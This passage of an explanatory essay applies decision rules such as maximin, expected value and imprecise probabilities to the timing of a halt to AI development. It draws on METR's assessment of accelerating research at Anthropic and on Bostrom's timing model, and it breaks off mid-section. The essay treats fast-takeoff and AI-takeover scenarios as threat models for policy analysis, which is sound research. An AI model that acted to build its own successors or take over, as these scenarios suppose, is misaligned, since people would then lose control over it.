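# Minimax regret and other robust decision rules for timing a halt to AI acceleration

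## What decision do the signs of an AI takeoff force, and what is unknown?

A robust decision rule is a method for choosing among options when nobody can say with confidence how likely their outcomes are. Economists, engineers and planners have developed several. Under maximin, the decision-maker picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, they compare each option with the choice that would have been best in hindsight, and pick the one whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. Analysts use info-gap analysis and robust decision making to find the errors and futures that would make a plan fail. In AI governance, these rules bear on whether and when to stop developing more capable AI once AI appears to be speeding up its own development.

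A takeoff is a period in which AI does so much of AI research that progress accelerates itself, as better models speed up the research that produces their successors. A halt is a stop to the development of more capable AI, whether governments order it or developers agree on it, and a pause is a halt meant to end. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, suspended the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Suspending releases is not itself a halt, because a company that withholds a model from its customers can still train the successor and use both models for its own research, which is where a takeoff would happen.

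Suppose a government, or a group of AI companies, sees progress speeding up and must choose between halting now and waiting a few months for better data. Halting now would mean giving up a great deal, needlessly if the speed-up doesn't last. Waiting would do little harm in that case, but if a takeoff has begun, those may be the months when a halt would have mattered.

Decision theorists describe such a choice with states and losses. A state is one way the world might be, such as "a fast takeoff has begun" or "false alarm". A loss is a number for how bad an option turns out in a given state, on a scale where 0 is best. Economists, following Frank Knight's usage of 1921, call a situation risk when the odds of the states are known and uncertainty when they are not. A roulette player faces risk, because anyone can count the pockets on the wheel. AI takeoff involves uncertainty, because there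 are no past takeoffs from which to estimate the odds. Deep uncertainty is broader and covers cases where people do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities, the model that connects actions to results, or the values at stake. It makes timing models such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's hard to use, because they need numbers as inputs.

### The evidence in late 2026

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has taken the closest outside look at the question. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies it studies, though they give it access and free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training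 compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks (roughly, those with a clear goal and a clear test of success) about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR's estimate rests largely on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval comes from one analysis of the data; other analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4, and METR has two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too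 low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their tentative guess that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It also reports that they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR saw the redacted material but found that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations".

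Five days after METR published, Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic says its newest model does not seem close to doing. The second requires capabilities to advance by two ordinary years' worth in one year. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling. In a securities filing of 10 November, it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The filing does not identify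 the future models or give the size or date of the speed-up. METR lists forecasts for future models among the things it could not share.

The estimated acceleration was already close to the early-warning threshold in the summer. Anthropic's August risk report put it at less than a factor of 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards "not crossed".

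Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark in June 2026, is older but is the fullest public account of the trend from inside a company. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a small training program run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

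People still lead in deciding what to work on, and the evidence there is weaker. For 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, Favaro and Clark had a separate Claude model judge whether the human's next step or an AI's was better. It rated the best model's step as better 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. For 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, it rated the models' steps as better only about 20% of the time.

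### Why the evidence fits several states

METR measured a speed over the past year, but a decision about a halt depends on how that speed changes next. One doubling is consistent with at least three possibilities.

In a *fast takeoff*, acceleration compounds so quickly that little time remains to respond. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes the case with a short calculation. A model's capability is roughly its training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up. If overall progress doubles while compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve at more than double their old rate. If they used to supply half of the growth, for example, they must improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments.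 In a simple economic model that weights the two equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so getting two to three times the output from the same compute takes four to nine times the labour. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, Cotra puts the effective gain in labour today at perhaps ten times. If that gain compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

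In a *slow takeoff*, AI contributes to its own progress, but bottlenecks limit the pace and leave time to see what is happening. Part of Cotra's reasoning also supports this state, because if ideas get harder to find, AI's help must keep growing just to sustain the doubled pace. Anthropic appeals to Amdahl's law, the principle from computing that the parts of a process nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. Its engineers have already met this limit, since people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. METR saw no decisive bottleneck, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, among other parts, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

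The third state is a *false alarm*, in which the speed-up is an artefact of measurement, a one-off gain, or real but confined to the sort of work that benchmarks can grade. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration that seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have sped up as much. Mowshowitz concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, although the data on unreleased models undermine that argument. Scientific American reported in June that sceptics read Anthropic's warnings as business strategy because they came within days of a confidential filing to go public, and quoted the computer scientist Mark Riedl on a "hype train". That suspicion may be fair when applied to a company's own report,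 but it is less convincing when applied to METR, which saw the internal data and faulted Anthropic for *under*stating the acceleration. It is harder to dismiss the milder possibility that work with a clear answer has sped up enormously but judgement about which work to do might not follow.

Favaro and Clark describe three futures that roughly match these states. In the first, the trend stalls; in the second, efficiency gains compound while people keep setting the direction; in the third, AI systems build their own successors. They think the first is unlikely and the second is the most likely on present evidence. The match is imperfect because their futures differ in who does the research, while the states here differ in how much time is left. For example, AI systems could build their own successors but still progress slowly because chips are scarce.

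People do put probabilities on the three, and some will turn out to be right, but the recent record of such forecasts is discouraging. Mowshowitz points out that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows these questions closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People also disagree about the model, since Cotra's tenfold figure depends on how labour and compute combine, and about how much delayed science and medicine they would accept for a lower chance of catastrophe, which is a question of values. The uncertainty is therefore deep in each of the senses above.

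### A loss table

The table below describes the choice using made-up losses, since nobody has measured the real ones. Its only purpose is to apply different decision rules to the same case.

| Option | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt now | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wait for one more round of evidence, and halt if it confirms a takeoff | 80 | 10 | 2 |
| Continue regardless | 100 | 100 | 0 |

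Halting now has a loss of 20 in every state, which represents the benefits people forgo and the difficulty of enforcement. Using the same loss in every state assumes that the halt works and that every developer near the frontier joins it. Waiting has a loss of 80 in a fast takeoff because the halt comes too late to prevent most of the damage. In a slow takeoff, the halt comes in time, and the loss is 10, less than for halting now, because the world has had some more months of useful development and safety researchers have better models to work with. In a false alarm, waiting has a loss of 2, which represents the effort of collecting the evidence and staying ready to halt.

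The bottom row contains the strongest assumption, that any takeoff nobody stops ends at 100. Anthropic says a better outcome is possible, in which the models turn out to be well-intentioned and capable enough to solve the safety problem themselves, or wise enough to stop if they can't. A reader who finds that plausible could replace the 100 with a smaller number.

### Halt now or later?

Many people who accept that AI development may have to stop at some point think it should not stop yet. Others think it should stop now, or as soon as possible. Nearly all the arguments on both sides are claims about particular entries in the table.

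Advocates of a halt argue that it takes time to arrange. They have to win over the public and policy-makers, work out how to track chips, open negotiations between rival countries, and reopen them when the first round fails. The eventual treaty might then take effect two years after signature. If so, "halt if it confirms" means "begin arranging a halt if it confirms", so the entry of 80 for waiting in a fast takeoff rises towards 100, and the 10 in a slow takeoff rises too. Advocates mention less often that the same delay applies to halting now. An order given today would not stop development today, so 20 is too low an entry for halting now in a fast takeoff. Waiting would still make the halt later by one round of evidence, but the argument may support building the machinery of a halt at once more than it supports any particular date for using it.

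Governments seem able to issue orders quickly when frightened, but enforcing a halt could take much longer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, late on a Friday afternoon, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models. Washington could perhaps tell the large American labs to stop just as abruptly and settle the details afterwards, though China might take longer. But the June order restricted access to finished models, while a halt has to reach training runs, which Anthropic considers far easier to conceal than missile silos. The arms-control regimes that Anthropic cites as precedents took decades to build.

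Advocates of an early halt also expect the first one to make the second easier. A major obstacle now is the belief that stopping is impossible, and a single working halt would refute it and leave behind trained inspectors and tested procedures. This would lower the figures in the top row, most of all the 20 under false alarm, because even an unnecessary halt would serve as a rehearsal. Opponents point out that several years after the Covid lockdowns, it is not obvious that countries are readier for the next pandemic, because scientific knowledge grew but so did organised opposition. The comparison is imperfect, since a halt to AI research would barely affect most people's daily lives. Whether practice helps probably depends on whether people think afterwards that the first attempt was fair and that it worked.

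Certainty may also come too late. To halt at the last safe moment, someone has to know that the next model will be dangerous and the present one is not, and nobody understands these systems well enough to know that. Anthropic's filings support this concern. In October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward, and a week later, Zinner found, it added that this had already happened. Benchmark trends also lag, because the research behind a model is finished before anyone can score the model.

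In the table, late evidence raises the 80. Unreliable evidence raises the 10, which assumes that another round of evidence would reveal a slow takeoff. If that evidence misses one slow takeoff in ten and development then continues, the average loss in a slow takeoff becomes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19, and nearly all the advantage over halting now is gone.

The most direct argument for waiting is that later models make better research assistants. A halt called at the last possible moment would leave safety researchers with the most capable AI they could safely have. Some add that the world can sustain a halt for only a limited time, perhaps a few months, and should not use up that time early. The first point is already included in the table, as part of why the entry for waiting in a slow takeoff is 10 rather than 20; someone who expects a great deal from AI assistants would set it lower. The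 second raises the entries for halting now in both takeoffs, because the halt would end before the dangerous period. But a limit of a few months makes most sense for a country or company acting alone, which can stop only until its rivals catch up. It is less clear why a broad international halt would have to be so short.

Rivals are the more serious problem. If one developer stops and the others carry on, a takeoff can still happen elsewhere. The entry for halting now under fast takeoff then rises from 20 towards 100, and the losses from stopping remain. Anthropic argues that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only lets the least cautious developers catch up, and that a pause by a single lab would mostly change who is in front. Proposals to limit the pace of development instead of stopping it have the same problem. Favaro and Clark therefore want the world to have the option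 of a slowdown or pause that each party can verify. They expect Anthropic would take part if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The constant 20 across the top row applies to that kind of halt, which does not yet exist.

A halt that turns out to have been unnecessary may also discredit the next one. If no danger appears and the economy suffers, people will be slower to listen a second time, so the 20 under false alarm should be higher. The rehearsal argument implies the opposite adjustment, and no one has good evidence on which effect is larger. The halt could also never end. Critics say nuclear regulators had every incentive to prevent accidents and none to let anyone build, and they expect an agency for halting AI to behave the same way. If a pause became a permanent ban on a harmless technology, the loss would far exceed 20. Much depends on the terms of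 the pause, and Anthropic holds that a credible one has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides.

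## When would expected-value reasoning call a halt, and why look further?

Someone who reasons by expected value weights each loss in the table by its probability and chooses the option with the lowest expected loss. Suppose they put a fast takeoff at 10%, a slow takeoff at 30% and a false alarm at 60%. Waiting then has an expected loss of 0.1 × 80 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 12.2. They should therefore wait, because halting now loses 20 in every state and continuing regardless has an expected loss of 40.

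If they keep the slow takeoff at 30%, each percentage point they move from "false alarm" to "fast takeoff" adds 0.78 to the expected loss of waiting. Waiting and halting have the same expected loss when the probability of a fast takeoff is 20%, and above that they should halt. This threshold depends little on how likely they think a slow takeoff is. It is about 23% if they think a slow takeoff is impossible and about 14% if they rule out a false alarm instead. Continuing regardless is best only for people who are nearly certain that there is no takeoff. Even someone who rules out a fast takeoff would have to give a slow one a probability of about 2% or less.

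The break-even probability is more sensitive to the losses. If a halt took effect so slowly that ordering one now in a fast takeoff lost 50 instead of 20, the break-even probability would rise from 20% to 32.5%. If waiting in a fast takeoff lost the full 100, the probability would fall to about 16%.

### What waiting is worth

Waiting does well at low probabilities because people who wait can choose again. Someone who already knew the state would halt at once in a fast takeoff, wait in a slow one and continue in a false alarm, for losses of 20, 10 and 0. With the probabilities above (10%, 30% and 60%), their average loss would be 5, against 12.2 for waiting. The difference of 7.2 is the expected value of perfect information, the most that anyone should give up to learn the state today. Fast takeoffs in which the evidence arrives too late account for 6 of this difference, and effort wasted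 on false alarms accounts for the other 1.2.

Waiting is therefore better only if the evidence arrives in time. If the evidence also came too late in a slow takeoff, waiting would lose 80 there too, its expected loss would be 33.2, and halting now would be better.

The evidence also has to be able to change the choice. If a government will continue whatever the next report shows, its expected loss is 41.2, which is the loss from continuing plus the effort of collecting evidence it ignores. If it will halt whatever the report shows, it will also halt in a false alarm, losing about 20 in that case. Its expected loss is then about 23, so it might as well halt now. This is a practical concern because much of what METR saw at Anthropic was ambiguous, and evidence that ambiguous could leave everyone's choice unchanged.

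### Bostrom's model

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives the fullest expected-value treatment of the timing question. Bostrom models a halt as a delay before launching superintelligence and measures outcomes by the remaining years of life of people alive today. On that measure, never launching is not a safe option, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares launching to risky surgery for a heart condition that will otherwise be fatal.

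In the simplest version, the only options are to launch now or never. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. Suppose a launch kills everyone with probability x. It raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The cut-off is so high because the prize is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years, it would be 33%.

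Most people would rather launch later and more safely, and the next version allows for that. The risk of catastrophe now falls by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances, while people go on dying of other causes. Write m₀ for the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40, or 2.5%), m₁ for the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r for the rate at which the risk shrinks. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. Another year of waiting removes some of the risk, but about 2.5% of people die during that year and miss the benefits of a success. The two effects balance, and life expectancy is highest, if the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to

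(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

The second column below gives this threshold, worked out from Bostrom's formula. The other columns give the delays he reports for three starting risks.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Delay from 20% | Delay from 50% | Delay from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
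| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. When progress is very slow, waiting achieves almost nothing, so the threshold is high and most starting risks are already below it. When progress is very fast, the threshold is low, but the risk falls to that level within a year or two. Long delays make sense only when progress is between these extremes and the starting risk is high. If the starting risk is 99% and there is no progress at all, the best choice is never to launch.

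The model probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Its constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years, but real deaths come mostly in old age. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population. With that rate in the formula, and risk falling by 10% a year, the threshold is about 6% instead of 19%. The threshold would rise as today's population aged, so the correction matters most for halts of a few months or years, the lengths now being discussed.

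Other assumptions can change the best delay just as much, without any new information about AI. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best delay in the basic model is zero. If people discount future years at 3%, it becomes 29 years, because the centuries they could gain count for less. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the best delay returns to zero, and adding a moderate aversion to risk raises it to 4.4 years.

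### When to pause, and what tests add

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety research always advances at the same pace. Until AGI exists (roughly, AI that matches people in all areas), researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use it as an assistant. He expects a burst of progress, followed by diminishing returns. In one scenario AGI is available now, and the risk falls at 70% a year for about four months, at 25% for the next year, at 5% for five years and at 2% after that. The best pause is 3.6 months if the starting risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. Each of these pauses ends when safety progress slows down. After a 1.3-year pause, a risk that started at 20% would still be about 10%.

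In this model, a year of delay is most valuable just after AGI arrives, so reaching AGI sooner can be better. If AGI would otherwise take ten years, safety progress until then is 5% a year and the starting risk is 20%, the best plan is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Under this model, it is better to let acceleration continue today and halt later.

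That advice depends on being able to pause after AGI arrives but before it is launched. Somebody has to recognise AGI when it arrives, keep it contained while researchers study it, and be confident that nobody else will launch first. A fast takeoff may leave no time for this. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so a pause of 1.3 years would need rivals to cooperate. He also lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, an exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, or algorithms and chips could keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden jump in AI development when it ends. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

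In the last version, nobody knows how dangerous the first AGI is. Its risk could be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, all equally likely at the start. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. In the appendices to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom has the decision-maker update the seven probabilities by Bayes' rule after each test, then launch or wait. Ignoring the improvement between tests, a single pass on this crude test lowers the average estimate of the risk from 50% to about 20%, and a single failure raises it to about 80%. But the test is poor at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% risk, because a system would pass 90% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second.

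With tests, the best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, instead of setting a launch date in advance. In a scenario where AGI is five years away, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, where AGI is available now, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk slightly, from 15% to 17%. Expected utility goes up in both. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. The same condition applies to waiting in the loss table.

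### Objections to the model

Many critics object that Bostrom counts only people who already exist, which leaves out all the later generations that extinction would prevent. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Oliver Habryka argues that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and that humanity might well have died out if they had. Bostrom replies that, all things considered, he doesn't endorse counting only existing people. He regards that view as one component of a more complicated ethics, and thinks it describes governments' behavior more accurately than impartial concern for everyone who might ever live does.

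An earlier model suggests how much the choice matters. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the risk of launching superintelligence against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, and warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more. A few per cent is still a large risk, but it is far below the 19% or 69% in Bostrom's basic model.

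Others say that Bostrom ignores what living people want. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, points out that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He thinks anyone planning a launch should first have the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent.

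Bostrom replies that concern for children favours delay but concern for ageing parents favours speed, so the two may roughly cancel. He leaves the wish that the world should not end to a separate analysis of extinction risk, which he has not yet written. On consent, he says the patient still decides about the surgery, and the calculation informs that decision. This is a fair reply, but the wish that humanity should survive is a preference that existing people have now, so a model of their interests cannot exclude it as a matter for future generations.

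Another objection is to the paper's footnote 21, where Bostrom says that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would be worthwhile under the simplest model. Nearly everyone would find that monstrous. Yet for anyone who cares at all about the future, it is better than a 96% chance of extinction, because the survivors could rebuild. So anyone who rejects the certain deaths seems to have even more reason to reject the risk of extinction. Bostrom responds that the cut-off shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that he never called such a risk acceptable. He adds that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even when the numbers match, and that some people care about inequality in the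 results as well as everyone's chances.

Finally, death is the worst possible outcome in the model. The commenter cousin_it suggests that getting alignment slightly wrong is at least as likely to lead to permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI as to death. If a failed launch were as bad as a successful one is good, the cut-off in the simplest model would drop from 97% to about 49%.

Most of these objections favour a later launch and a lower tolerance for risk. But they concern what Bostrom counts, so someone could accept them all and still reason by expected value, using different losses.

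### The case against relying on the probabilities

A more general difficulty is that the recommendation depends heavily on a guessed probability. Bostrom cites people who think a 1-in-10 chance of annihilation would justify an indefinite moratorium, and also Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard doom as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best choice in his basic model is to launch at once when the starting risk is 10%, but to delay launch by 15.5 years when it is 95%. The loss table has the same problem, since someone who puts the probability of a fast takeoff at 5% should wait, while someone who puts it at 50% should halt today.

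Averaging the two estimates doesn't settle the question, because the result depends on how they are weighted. With equal weights, the probability of a fast takeoff is 27.5%, which is above the break-even point, so halting has the higher expected value. If the lower estimate gets four times the weight of the higher one, the probability is 14%, and waiting has the higher expected value. Nobody has better grounds for choosing the weights than for the original estimates.

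Defenders of expected value have a strong reply, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage assumed nothing about probabilities and started with axioms that a coherent person's preferences between options should satisfy. For example, the person can rank any two options, and the rankings never go in a circle. Another axiom, the sure-thing principle, requires the person, when comparing two options, to ignore any state in which both have the same result. Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all the axioms chooses as if they assigned a probability to every state and a utility to every outcome, and maximised expected utility.

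A decision can therefore imply a probability even when the decision-maker refuses to name one. A minister who accepts the losses in the table, puts a slow takeoff at 30% and decides to wait is acting as if a fast takeoff had a probability of at most 20%. It would be better to state that number so that other people could dispute it. Anyone whose choices fit no set of probabilities must be breaking at least one of the axioms, and ought to be able to say which one and why.

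Many people break Savage's axioms, and some are happy to even on reflection. Daniel Ellsberg gave the best-known example in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, since the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely. These people prefer to bet on known odds. Savage's theorem shows that this is foolish only if one already accepts the sure-thing principle. The theorem also doesn't determine which probabilities to have, so two ministers can satisfy every axiom, read the same report from METR, and reach opposite decisions about a halt.

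### Ranges instead of single numbers

Some philosophers conclude that a person with little evidence should have a range of probabilities instead of one. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability* describes an object that may land on either of two sides. At first, a wide range of probabilities for side A seems reasonable. After a friend reports that the object landed on side A about half the time, the range narrows towards 50%. The width of the range shows how ambiguous the evidence is, which a single number would not show. Not all standard Bayesians accept that this is a better way to represent ambiguity.

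When a probability is given as a range, each option has many expected values, so choosing between options requires a new decision rule. Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written a series of essays on the problem, proposes the maximality rule, under which one option is preferred to another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in the range. *A note against the maximality rule* gives the example of someone who thinks the probability that an AI pause would lower existential risk is somewhere between 0.45 and 0.65. If the good a pause would do by lowering the risk equals the harm it would do otherwise, pausing has a lower expected value than continuing at 0.45 and a higher one at 0.65, so the rule favours neither.

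The loss table gives a similar result. If the probability of a fast takeoff ranges from 5% to 30% and that of a slow one stays at 30%, the expected loss of waiting ranges from 8.3 to 27.8. The expected loss of halting now is 20, which falls within that range, so the rule does not rank the two options. It does rule out continuing regardless, which is worse than either at every point in the range.

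DiGiovanni thinks the real situation is much worse than this, because of what the essays call unawareness. People can describe the future only in broad categories such as "misaligned AI takes over", and each covers an enormous variety of worlds, some far better than others. There are also possibilities that nobody has thought of. We can't assume that these cancel out, because the possibilities people have thought of are not a fair sample. They depend on what people find interesting and whom they talk to. Bostrom's fourteen ways for a pause to backfire illustrate the problem, since a reader who had thought of only four would have had a different view of pausing, and there may be a fifteenth. On this view, a range of expected values that reflects this unawareness is so wide for any option that it overlaps with the range for every other. As *From Cluelessness to Clarity* summarises the conclusion,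 there is no justified reason to prefer pausing AI to continuing it, or the other way round.

The conclusion concerns only what is best impartially, for everyone affected over all of time. A government that mainly wants its own citizens to survive the next ten years has a smaller question, which it may be able to answer. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that DiGiovanni never specifies who the "we" in the argument is, and calls the argument's most radical interpretations implausible. The maximality rule is also very demanding. In the pause example, the worst case is slightly bad and the best case is good by three times as much, but the rule treats this the same as an even split. *From Cluelessness to Clarity* argues that the rule is a choice and not a fact about the world, and proposes comparing the worst case of each option instead, but this also produces a tie on the AI pause.

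*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines robust satisficing, a less demanding standard that is popular among the engineers and planners who deal with deep uncertainty. To satisfice is to accept an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. A robust satisficer chooses an option that does reasonably well across a wide range of plausible scenarios. Suppose any loss of 20 or less in the loss table is good enough. Halting now is then good enough in all three states, waiting in two and continuing in one, so a robust satisficer would halt.

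Mogensen and Thorstad discuss two challenges to this rule. One is that robustness might just be probability under another name. Saying that waiting is good enough in two states out of three sounds much like giving it a two-thirds chance of success. The fraction also depends on how people divide up the states. If they split "fast takeoff" into one led by an American company and one led by a Chinese company, waiting is good enough in only two states out of four, though nothing about the world has changed. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this concern important but suggest that it may be answerable.

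The other challenge is to explain why anyone should settle for "good enough" when they could look for the option that does *best* across the scenarios. Mogensen and Thorstad draw on the theory of approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable and the candidate with the most votes wins. Robust satisficing works in much the same way if each scenario is a voter and each option a candidate, and they argue that it may share the virtues that supporters claim for approval voting. The result can depend on what counts as acceptable. If the limit is a loss of 15 instead of 20, halting now gets no votes, waiting gets two and continuing gets one, so the same rule favours waiting.

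## Does planning for the worst case mean halting at once?

Maximin uses no probabilities at all. If L(a, s) is the loss from option a in state s, the rule is to

choose a to minimise maxₛ L(a, s).

The decision-maker finds the largest loss in each row of the table and chooses the row where that loss is smallest. The rule's name comes from versions that count gains instead of losses and maximise the minimum gain. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the rule for drawing conclusions from data. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1949) attached a loss to every pairing of a decision with a true state of affairs, and proved that a choice with the smallest worst case exists under fairly weak conditions. He drew on the theory of two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The decision-maker chooses as though an opponent would see the choice and then pick the most damaging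 state.

In the loss table, the worst losses are 20 for halting now, 80 for waiting and 100 for continuing regardless. Halting is therefore the maximin choice, and would remain so even if it lost 79 in every state. With a loss that high, someone reasoning by expected value would have to be about 99% sure of a fast takeoff before halting.

### Worst cases over a set of probabilities

Most people who follow AI closely know something about the odds. They may be unable to choose between 5% and 30% for a fast takeoff and still think 95% absurd. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, adapted maximin for such people, and the version they published in 1989 became a classic of decision theory. The decision-maker keeps a set C of probability models, works out each option's expected loss under every model P in the set, and judges the option by the highest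 result:

choose a to minimise max over P in C of Σₛ P(s) L(a, s).

Gilboa and Schmeidler start from another of Ellsberg's examples. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, while a second holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. People don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the first urn. If someone who has to bet on the second urn tosses a coin to pick the colour, their chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains, so mixing the two bets removes the uncertainty about the odds. Under the standard independence axiom, a close relative of Savage's sure-thing principle, they cannot prefer this hedge to simply choosing a colour.

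Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms allow a person to value hedging. Their axiom of uncertainty aversion holds that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. They keep a weaker form of independence, which applies only when both options are mixed with the same certain outcome, since a certain outcome cannot serve as a hedge. Like Savage, they require a consistent ranking of options. They also require that preferences have no sudden jumps and that the person never prefers an option that is worse in every state. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone who satisfies these axioms chooses as if they ranked options by their lowest expected utility across a set of probability models. A sixth axiom, that the person is not indifferent between all options, makes the set unique.

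If the probability of a fast takeoff is anywhere from 5% to 30% and that of a slow one is 30%, the highest expected losses are 20 for halting now, 27.8 for waiting and 60 for continuing. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule therefore selects halting now, whereas DiGiovanni's maximality rule could not rank halting against waiting on the same numbers. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* combines the two rules in one theory. It calls a choice objectively rational if it passes a test like DiGiovanni's and subjectively rational if it passes Gilboa and Schmeidler's, so halting now is subjectively but not objectively rational in this example.

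The choice depends on the most pessimistic model in the set. If no model put the probability of a fast takeoff above 15%, waiting would lose at most 16.1 on average, and the decision-maker would wait. The break-even probability is still 20%, as it was for expected value, but the decision-maker now compares it with the most pessimistic model's probability instead of their own best guess. The rule is the same as ordinary expected-value reasoning when the set has only one model, and the same as Wald's rule when it has every possible model.

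### A rival that does not stop

The original table assumes that every developer near the frontier joins the halt. Suppose there is a fourth state, in which a less careful rival overtakes whoever halts.

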